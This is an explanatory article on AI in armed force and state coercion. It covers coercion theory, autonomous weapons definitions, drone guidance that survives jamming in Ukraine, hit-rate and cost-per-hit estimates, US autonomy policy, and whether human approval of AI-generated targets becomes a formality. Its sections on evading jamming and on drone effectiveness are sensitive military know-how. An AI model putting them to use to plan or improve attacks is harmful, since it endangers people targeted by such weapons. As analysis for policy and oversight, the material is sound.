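# AI and hard power: artificial intelligence in armed force, intelligence and state coercion

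## Hard power, coercion and the kinds of AI involved

Hard power is a state's ability to get its way by force or the threat of force. Armies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets in aerial images and to plan strikes, intelligence services use it to get through more material than their analysts could read, and police forces use it to match faces in a crowd against a list. A few weapons choose their own targets once someone has switched them on. Whether these uses make states more powerful, or the world more dangerous, depends on what a state wants from force and how much decision-making it has handed to machines. Scholars of strategy have had terms for the aims of force since the 1960s, but the terms for the kinds of AI involved are newer and used more loosely.

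In *Soft Power*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2005) distinguished hard power, the ability to coerce, from soft power, the ability to attract and persuade. He traced hard power to a country's economic and military might, so his definition includes trade embargoes. The narrower sense, force and the threat of force, excludes embargoes but includes the force a state uses at home. Three parts of the state hold this kind of power. Armed forces fight other states and armed groups. Intelligence services find out what opponents have and what they intend, and some also break into foreign computer networks. Police and internal security services watch, arrest and confine people under the state's rule.

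### Brute force and coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling drew the basic distinction between brute force, "taking what you want", and coercion, "making someone give it to you". Brute force works directly on the opponent's body, weapons or land and needs nobody's consent. Coercion works on the opponent's decision. The coercer threatens harm, or does some and threatens more, so that the opponent chooses to give way. Schelling wrote that hunting down the Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion. The dead might have looked much the same either way, but the purpose differed, so nobody can tell from a weapon alone, or from the software that aims it, whether a state is coercing or simply destroying.

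Brute force succeeds when a state uses it, whereas coercion succeeds best when the state only threatens harm. Coercion also requires more knowledge, because the coercer has to know what the opponent values, and the opponent has to know which behaviour will bring the harm on and which will avert it. A threat therefore needs an assurance that obedience will avert the harm, since someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to obey. Schelling applied the same reasoning to policing. Authorities who use jail just to keep criminals from doing harm measure success by how many they lock up, while those who use it as a threat measure success by how few they have to lock up.

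Coercion can take the form of deterrence, which is meant to stop an actor from doing something, or compellence, which is meant to make an actor do something or stop what it is already doing. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an illustration Schelling used in *The Art of Commitment*, involved both. The United States first tried to deter the Soviet Union from installing weapons in Cuba by warning against it, and failed. President Kennedy then had to compel the Soviets to remove the missiles. The burden of acting moved to him, because the missiles could stay where they were unless he did something, so he sent the fleet to blockade the island. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and whoever makes it hopes it will. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and whoever makes it has to convey how far the other side must retreat and why no further demand will follow. The target also has to give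 way publicly. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, a study of nuclear threats, cite that embarrassment as the reason scholars generally think compellence is harder than deterrence.

Soldiers do not always distinguish between these terms. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, a draft of American joint doctrine used "compellence" for what Schelling called brute force. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, set out to move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Schelling had likened deterrence to statics and compellence to dynamics, so the memo's "dynamic pressure" sounds much closer to compellence than to deterrence.

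Coercers also differ in whether they threaten punishment, which hurts something the opponent values, or denial, which makes the opponent's plan fail. The American threat to destroy Soviet society after a surprise attack was pure punishment because, as Schelling noted, the deaths would have done nothing to stop the attack. The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), uses Vietnam to illustrate denial. From 1965 to 1968, American aircraft bombed the North to make it end the insurgency in the South, and failed. In 1972, a very similar campaign helped bring the North into negotiations and halted its operations in the South for several years. The later bombing killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, so heavier punishment cannot explain the result. The North had switched from guerrilla war, which bombers could do little about, to a conventional invasion, which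 air power and the South Vietnamese army together could defeat.

Pape studied 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to 1991 and concluded that coercion most often worked through denial and rarely, if ever, through punishment. His count rests on judgements about why governments gave in, some of which are disputable. He attributes Serbia's decision to give up Kosovo in 1999, after weeks of NATO bombing, to fear of a ground invasion that never took place. He also says that a state that wins through coercion usually saves little time or cost compared with fighting the war out.

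### Credibility, second strikes and strategic stability

A threat is credible to the extent that its target believes it will be carried out, and capability alone does not make it so. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, knew that the United States had nuclear weapons but doubted that it would "trade New York for Paris", that is, use them to defend an ally and so invite a nuclear attack on itself. Schelling's answer to this problem was a threat that leaves something to chance. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers on one rope. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, and the risk of an accident may persuade the other to give in.

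Nuclear threats are hard to believe largely because of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that attacks an opponent with a secure second strike must expect devastation in return. Missile submarines and lorry-mounted missiles provide this capability because an attacker cannot easily find them all. When the nuclear policy scholar James Acton surveyed the nuclear-armed states in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), every one had missile submarines, lorry-mounted missiles or both.

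Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race for arms in peacetime (arms-race stability). Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, gives the same two conditions for nuclear-armed adversaries. Schelling had explained how crisis instability arises. If each side's weapons could destroy the other's on the ground, each has some reason to shoot first and knows that the other does too, so the fear of a first strike becomes a motive for launching one. Over years, the same fear leads states to build or move weapons. Early in 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that American officials had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. Acton thinks this was part of why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.

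Diplomats often use "strategic stability" to mean the absence of war between nuclear powers, or even friendly relations in general. Acton proposes a definition narrower than the usual two-part one, under which a relationship is stable if neither side has, or sees, an incentive to change its forces out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. He accepts his critics' point that wars begin over politics and not over the vulnerability of missile silos. He claims only that, once relations have broken down for whatever reason, neither side should feel pushed into firing by the fear that the other is about to. He also counts non-nuclear weapons that could destroy nuclear forces, which raises the question of software that helps to find those forces.

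Stability and coercion are hard to reconcile, because a state can gain leverage over an opponent by raising the risk of disaster for both sides. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a reassessment of Schelling's work, points out that he argued for both stability and coercion and that the United States pursued both.

### Three kinds of AI

Recognition models take in an image, a radar return or a radio signal and label what is there, such as a lorry, a missile launcher or a particular face. Engineers train such a model on many examples that people have already labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match the human ones. The model then gives each new picture a score for every label, and somebody has to choose the score at which the software flags an object. A lower threshold finds more launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers. Accuracy usually drops when the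 scene looks unlike the training pictures, such as when a model trained on desert images is used in snow.

Developers train language models on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word, then train them further to follow instructions. One model can summarise a report, translate it and write computer code without being built specifically for any of those tasks. It can also write fluent sentences that are false. CamoGPT, an army chatbot with 75,000 users according to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*, is one such system and can process classified data. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and many of them handle images as well as text. An AI agent is such a model connected to software tools and run in a loop. The model chooses a step, such as searching a database, the software carries it out and returns the result, and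 the model chooses the next step. A person may review every step or only the finished product.

Software that steers machines runs a much faster loop. Many times a second, it uses cameras, satellite navigation or motion sensors to estimate where a vehicle is, compares that with where the vehicle should be, and adjusts the motors or fins. Autopilots have long done this with equations that engineers wrote. Some newer controllers learn part of the job by practising in simulation. Most military systems combine several techniques. For example, a drone that follows a car needs a recognition model to track the car in the camera image and control software to fly after it.

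### How much the machine decides

The degree of delegation is how much of a decision people hand to a machine. Four steps are enough to describe it.

| Degree | What the machine does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Sorts or describes data | Draw the conclusions and decide | A model summarises a day's intercepted messages |
| Recommends | Proposes an action | Accept, change or reject it | A planner suggests which ships should carry which units |
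| Acts unless stopped | Starts the action after a warning | Can cancel within the time allowed | A defence computer counts down to firing at a missile |
| Acts without review | Carries out the action | Set the conditions beforehand | A gun in automatic mode fires at whatever meets its criteria |

The scale applies to individual decisions, so one system can be at several points on it. A gun may choose when to fire even though a captain decided to switch it on. The written procedure can also overstate human control, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is in effect working with a machine that acts unless stopped.

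Many military staff can use AI while delegating little to it. GenAI.mil, a US military platform that opened in December 2025, gives staff access to commercial language models, mostly for office work. In September 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) cited an official as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher count a day later. When a supply officer asks a chatbot to draft a transport plan, the chatbot only recommends a plan, which the officer can reject. Staff have also built some 100,000 agents on the platform, and these could take delegation further, depending on what each may do without approval.

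The Phalanx gun has few operators by comparison, and in automatic mode it is at the far end of the scale. It is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the radar-guided gun can by itself search for a threat, evaluate it, track it, fire and check whether it has destroyed the target. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds. An operator would have no time to review each shot. The navy first installed the gun in 1980, on the USS *Coral Sea*, decades before large language models existed, so delegating this much to a machine does not require advanced AI.

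### From DART to an "AI-first" force

AI entered military work through logistics. In 1991, during the Gulf War, American planners began using the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which scheduled the movement of troops and supplies and checked whether a transport plan would work. Developers had built the prototype in eight weeks. DART used an older approach to AI, in which programmers wrote planning rules instead of training a model on examples, and planners still made the decisions. By 1995 it had saved as much money as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had invested in AI over the previous thirty years. Recognition models became prominent in 2017 with Project Maven, which used them to analyze drone video.

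Language models followed within a few years. In May 2023 Scale AI (2023), a data company, announced the first deployment of one on a classified network, for the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks and has supported American forces since June 2024. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among Claude's uses. In January 2026 the secretary of war ordered the department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force. Four months later eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their models on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026).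 By September the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

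## Weapons that select and attack targets on their own

Most of the software described so far informs people or makes recommendations. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This wording follows the American definition, which DefenseScoop (2023) quoted when the Pentagon updated its policy. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence, and the word "select" is the hardest part to interpret. Just Security, a law and policy site, has argued that "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning and that people use it loosely for any weapon without constant human control.

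### Hard cases

A landmine needs no further human action once a soldier has armed it. Whether it counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what "selecting" a target means. Every mine counts if selecting means only responding to a trigger, but a simple pressure mine does not if selecting means telling one object from another, because it reacts only to weight. Governments regulate mines under separate treaties, so the classification makes little practical difference.

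The Phalanx gun in automatic mode fits the definition. The American wording explicitly covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so the gun still qualifies when a sailor stands ready to stop it.

With a homing missile, a person picks a target, such as a tank or an aircraft, and fires, and the missile steers itself. American policy calls this semi-autonomous because the operator selected the target. The same category includes missiles that lock on only after launch, which are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons. The operator fires at something the missile's sensor has not yet detected, and the missile attacks what it finds. The policy defines semi-autonomous weapons as those "intended" to attack only what an operator selected, so the classification depends partly on whether the operator correctly predicts what else will be in the sensor's view.

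A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it has something to attack. Only some are autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy meets the definition because it circles until it detects a radar's emissions and then dives on that radar, although nobody chose that one in particular. It has been on sale since the 1990s, when China bought some. Russia's Lancet does not meet the definition when a ground crew chooses its target. It usually works with a reconnaissance drone, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The crew watches the reconnaissance video at a ground station, picks a target and sends the Lancet the target's coordinates and picture.

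The most common hard case today is a drone that locks on to a target its pilot picked. Like a homing missile, it is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, but a software update can change that. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told The New York Times (*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone*, 2025) that its software can hunt for a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank, identify it and hit it without a pilot. A person still chose to attack oil tanks, but the software determines which object in view is one. For a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, American policy requires the operator to have selected an individual target or a specific group, and an instruction to hit any oil tank the drone finds is hard to fit into that definition.

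### Why jamming led to onboard guidance

The typical weapon of the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, which a pilot flies through video goggles. It misses far more often than published footage suggests. Front-line operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* said that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time. Very skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time.

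Jamming is a large part of the reason. A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands, the video or the satellite navigation signal, and drowns them out. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each with a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses the drone in the last seconds of its approach. Larger jammers with their own generators cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jamming often cuts off Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and the link can lag by two or three seconds, during which a lorry doing 64 km/h travels 36 to 53 metres.

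Engineers found two main ways around jamming. One is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. The cable adds weight, which reduces range and payload. Even so, Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that the share of these drones among those used by Ukraine's National Guard had grown from about a fifth to 70%. The other is to have an onboard computer steer the drone's final approach. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that this "largely solved" the jamming problem, first on FPV drones in 2025 and then, from spring 2026, on fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. The National Guard's figure suggests that he overstates the case, because a force with a working AI remedy for jamming would have had less reason to put up with cables.

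### Lock, track, steer, strike

A pilot still flies most AI-guided drones from take-off until the target comes into view. To lock on, the pilot puts a cursor over the target and flips a switch, and the software stores what that part of the picture looks like. The software then tracks the target by searching each new video frame for the same pattern and measuring how far it has moved. A second program steers the drone until it hits something, adjusting the motors to keep the target in the right place in the picture as the drone descends.

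The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, divides the work in this way and adds a neural network that keeps redrawing the target's outline. Its module, a camera and a small computer board, costs $50 to $100. The module works without a radio link, so if the pilot locks on from a kilometre away and the jammer reaches 300 metres, the drone no longer needs the link by the time it fails. If the jamming starts further out, another Ukrainian system, VGI-9, has a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone and the pilot can take over again.

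The New York Times described one such attack at Borysivka, near the Russian border. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones that one pilot sent against a warehouse. Another pilot then flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and locked it on to the building. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall. The newspaper also watched a trial of Underdog, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. A driver tried for half an hour to shake off a drone and could not. The conditions were easy, with daylight, a single slow car, and no trees or power lines in the way.

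Many of these systems do not identify what kind of object they are following. The homing software on Russia's cheap Molniya drone follows a moving object that stands out from its background, whether that is a tank or a tractor. Others, such as the Ukrainian ZIR kit, include a recognition model. ZIR can pick out infantry, lorries, artillery and tanks from about a kilometre away.

Long-range drones automate more of the route than of the final approach. Ukraine's Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself, but CSIS found that people mostly steered its final approach by hand. Advanced drones of this class navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, along routes of more than 1,000 waypoints.

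### How many drones have it, and how often they hit

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. By the end of 2025 NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 Underdog modules, but the New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most wounds. Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic homing, and CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025.

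The share for 2026 is harder to establish because the official totals do not separate guided drones from piloted ones. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports that Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, counted 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) cites Fedorov's later estimate of drones' share of battlefield strikes. Neither figure includes the number of drones launched, so neither can be used to calculate a hit rate.

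The most widely quoted hit rates come from CSIS, which says that guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they don't come from a controlled trial, and some of those companies sell the guidance modules. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, cited by DroneXL (2026), also advertises direct hits in over 70% of attacks. "Success" is loosely defined, since operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which usually means hitting the tank but not necessarily its weak spot.

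Technicians at the front told the New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. AI guidance could still raise the average hit rate substantially if most pilots are not very skilled and most valuable targets have jammers. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reviewed both sides' programmes in mid-2025 and concluded that the battlefield AI revolution had not yet arrived. Axe's report a year later describes much wider use but does not establish how much more often the drones hit their targets.

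### Drones and dollars per hit

If each drone independently has the same chance *p* of hitting, an attacker needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. The chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies both formulas to the rates above. *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) gives a price of $400 for one FPV model. The table assumes that price for a plain FPV drone and $500 for a drone with a guidance module.

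| Type of flight | Chance of a hit | Drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted, low estimate | 10% | 10 | 22 | $4,000 |
| Piloted, high estimate | 20% | 5 | 11 | $2,000 |
| Piloted by an expert | 50% | 2 | 4 | $800 |
| Guided, low estimate | 70% | 1.4 | 2 | about $710 |
| Guided, high estimate | 80% | 1.25 | 2 | about $625 |

Raising the hit rate from 20% to 70% cuts the drones needed per hit from 5 to about 1.4, and the module would pay for itself even if it cost $1,000. For an expert who already hits half the time, it saves less than $100 per hit. The main benefit is then that an army short of experts can send novices, since soldiers learn to use guided drones in half an hour to a day.

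The weakest assumption is that each drone succeeds or fails independently of the others. At Borysivka the jammers stopped both piloted drones and might well have stopped ten more, so the table understates the value of guidance near a strong jammer. It probably overstates that value where nobody is jamming, because piloted drones should do better there.

Cheap guidance also changes which weapons an army buys. A Lancet costs around $50,000, and Russia launched roughly 400 of them in September 2025, worth about $20 million. The Molniya started at about $300 and reaches about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link. Even at $5,000 each, the 2,200 Molniya-2s launched that month would have cost $11 million, about half as much as the Lancets for more than five times as many launches.

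The price gap is wider still between attacking drones and the missiles that defenders fire at them. Public estimates put the cost of a propeller-driven Shahed, the long-range attack drone Russia uses most, in the tens of thousands of dollars, and that of a Patriot interceptor missile at around $4 million. A defender who fires one Patriot at a Shahed spends about as much as a hundred Shaheds cost. The argument that cheap drones favour weaker states relies on such ratios. The $400 drone that destroyed a $19 million helicopter is a poorer guide to relative costs, because nobody publishes the total cost of the drones that missed.

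### Interceptors and ground robots

To reduce the cost of shooting down drones with missiles, Ukraine uses interceptor drones, which are small, fast aircraft that ram incoming drones or blow up next to them. Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds, which are harder to catch. Ukraine was shooting down 55% of these in September 2026 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). In the last week of November it shot down 77% of them and neutralised 91% of other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). By early December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate for jets at 80% (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The rise from 55% to 80% means Russia has to launch 5 jet drones for each one that gets through, up from about 2.2.

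The interception rates cover every method of defence, so it is unclear how much of this improvement comes from AI. Katola's *From laser to F-16 cannon* (2026) counted six ways Ukrainians had downed jet drones within 13 days, including a laser still too immature for mass production. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that failures of the Starlink satellite network threatened the gains, which suggests that the defence still relies heavily on communications.

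On 8 December 2026, Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reported a Ukrainian claim that an AI-guided interceptor had downed a jet-powered Geran-5 head-on. A head-on approach is especially hard for a human pilot because the two aircraft close at their combined speed, which leaves very little time to correct the course. Onboard guidance should therefore help more here than in a chase from behind.

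Ground robots are further behind. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. The vehicles cleared mines and fired machine guns, but people operated all of them remotely. In November 2026 a Ukrainian brigade said that its ground robot had shot down a jet Shahed (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). Neither case is evidence that a robot chose its own target. A machine gun on an unmanned vehicle keeps its crew out of danger whether or not a computer aims it.

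### The V2U and the search for a swarm

Russia's V2U drone is the strongest candidate for a new weapon that is autonomous in the strict sense. It has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres and carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. The best evidence is the hardware of V2Us that Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025. These drones had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have given them orders after launch. They carried a powerful Nvidia computer, reportedly running YOLOv5, a freely available recognition model.

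The evidence from the V2Us' behaviour is weaker. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets the attack as autonomous. However, V2Us recovered in the following two months still contained mobile-network modems, so an operator could have been involved in the May attack. In December 2025 the New York Times wrote that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a combat mission. That is compatible with CSIS's interpretation, because people still plan a V2U's mission, and a weapon need only select and attack targets by itself to meet the definition.

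A swarm is a group of drones that share information, make decisions and adjust to one another without a person directing each one. V2Us fly in groups of six or seven and regroup after losing a member. They may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though CSIS says this is an inference from images. In early 2025, CSIS found that Ukraine had tried swarming only in small experiments. Ukrainian software can now pass control of drones between pilots and coordinate tightly timed attacks, but people remain in charge.

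Announcements about drone swarms have gone far beyond what has been demonstrated. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented Grom, an unmanned combat aircraft that was supposed to lead up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Three years later the company was still showing a revised airframe, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. CSIS found no sign that Russia had fielded a swarm of this kind. In China, a state electronics company released video in 2020 of small attack drones launching in quick succession from tubes on a lorry. Launching many drones at once is a real capability, but it does not show that they can coordinate an attack.

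### American programmes

The United States began Replicator, its best-known effort, in 2023. The aim was to field thousands of cheap unmanned systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers. Albon (2024), in *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon’s Replicator buying push*, reported that a second phase turned to defence against small drones. By the following January, Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, was questioning whether Replicator would last.

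Its successors are larger but, for now, mostly still planned. In July 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). The Drone Dominance Program, which tests small drones in competitions called Gauntlets, now plans to buy about 60,000 from its latest winners (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Ukraine built that many every eleven days in 2024. Hegseth has asked Congress for $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, if the internal documents that President Zelensky described are genuine.

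In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. A memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind. The command's name refers to autonomy, but the memo describes its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which may include drones that a remote pilot fully controls. The budget and purchase totals are therefore a poor guide to how many autonomous weapons the United States will have.

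### Where onboard guidance fails

Range is the most basic limit. Ukrainian recognition software finds targets from about a kilometre away in combat and up to two in good conditions, and NORDA's lock also reaches two kilometres. The pilot must first fly the drone that close, and a jammer that covers a much wider area, or an intervening hill, can defeat the attack before the target is locked.

Bad weather and poor visibility degrade the images that the software uses to recognise and track targets. Developers quoted by The Gaze, a Ukrainian outlet, caution that the software reacts differently as conditions change. Fast or camouflaged targets are hard to track, and cheap computers and small batteries limit how much processing a drone can do and for how long.

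CSIS says that recognition models can spot decoys and camouflage that deceive a human eye, but that engineers must keep retraining them as the enemy changes its methods. A drone with only a pixel lock cannot recognise a decoy, so it will hit a plywood launcher that the pilot mistakes for a real one. If the pilot mistakes a family car for a military one and the link then fails, nobody can call the drone off.

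Decoys also work against the defenders, because they can draw fire even though they aren't built to strike. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, calculated that about 17% of all the Shahed-type drones Russia launched in December 2025 hit something, but that the rate was 28% when only strike drones were counted.

Some countermeasures are physical rather than electronic. Soldiers on both sides string mesh between poles and weld cages onto vehicles, and these barriers stop self-guided drones as well as piloted ones. Self-guided drones may even do worse against nets, since a good pilot can look for a gap, while a simple tracker heads straight for the vehicle.

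## What human control over the use of force requires

People use "control" over an attack to mean four different roles. Someone may approve each attack before it happens, or watch an attack under way and be able to stop it. A commander may set limits beforehand, such as the area, the hours and the kinds of target. Someone may also have to answer for the result afterwards. If a pilot locks a drone on to a lorry and then loses the radio link, the pilot has chosen the target but can no longer call off the attack, so whether a person controlled it depends on which role is meant.

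An attack can involve some of these roles and lack others. When a Phalanx gun fires in automatic mode, the captain has set the limits by switching it on and a sailor may be able to stop it, but nobody approves each burst. Once a Russian V2U without a modem has taken off, nobody can stop it, so the only human control is the limits its crew programmed. People who expect to answer for an attack have a reason to take care beforehand, although answering for it afterwards does not change the attack.

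### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It relies mainly on limits set in advance and does not require anyone to approve each attack. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

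An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against objects such as missiles are exempt, so a Phalanx with a sailor standing by would not need review. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, so how the Pentagon classifies a weapon can determine whether it needs review. Under the directive's glossary, an operator who chooses only a general class or type of target has not selected a target, so a drone that hunts for any oil tank would generally need review. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), some weapons can already run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use.

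The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. A program that recommends 1,000 targets a day therefore needs no senior review under the directive, as long as a person orders each strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should also cover this software, because people still picture a drone or a missile when they read it. A wider definition would extend the rules to the stage where much of the target selection now happens. It could also send so many programs to the same few officials that their approval became a formality.

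In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former marine, asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding or reduced human judgement. He warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident, so that host countries would withdraw American basing rights, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have finished one without releasing it, and the memorandum also provides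 for a classified annex. Congress has been working on its own rules, and a Senate committee approved some of them in the summer, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Human judgement and "meaningful human control"

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Some official documents mix it with other terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes one British policy that requires "appropriate human oversight" and a wider British framework that requires "meaningful human control".

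The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that judgement can end at launch. A commander who knows the weapon and the area may judge that it will attack only radars, and then release it, whereas "control" suggests that a person's influence extends to the individual attack. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum, so the directive may not require any judgement about a particular shot, as with a defensive gun. American diplomats defended this flexibility in a 2018 working paper, arguing that what matters is whether the machine carries out the commander's intention and that more manual control does not always help. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "operator" but not this phrase.

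"Meaningful human control" is also a vague term, but the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it. A tracker that follows whatever stands out from its background meets the first condition poorly, because it would follow an ambulance as readily as a tank. On this account, a person who presses an approval button has control only if they understand what will follow.

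### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of AI-assisted targeting argue that a person can approve every strike and still control none of them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Approval controls an attack only if the reviewer would notice and reject a bad recommendation.
2. To do that, the reviewer needs time, information the machine did not supply, the competence to judge it and real freedom to refuse.
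3. Fast AI-assisted targeting often removes at least one of these.
4. Approval in such operations is therefore often a formality.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The third is a claim about how armies staff and train, so whether it is true can vary between headquarters.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew fired, and both airmen in the jet died. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

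Time is the easiest of the four conditions to calculate. A day has 1,440 minutes, so if *R* reviewers are on duty at every hour and *N* targets a day need a decision, each target gets 1,440 × *R*/*N* minutes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. It used Claude through the Maven Smart System, software built by the American company Palantir in which US forces combine sensor data, identify targets and plan strikes. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a rate of 5,000 in a single day from a book on Project Maven. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, each target would get about 29 minutes at 1,000 targets a day and under 6 minutes at 5,000. If two people must check every target,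 these times halve.

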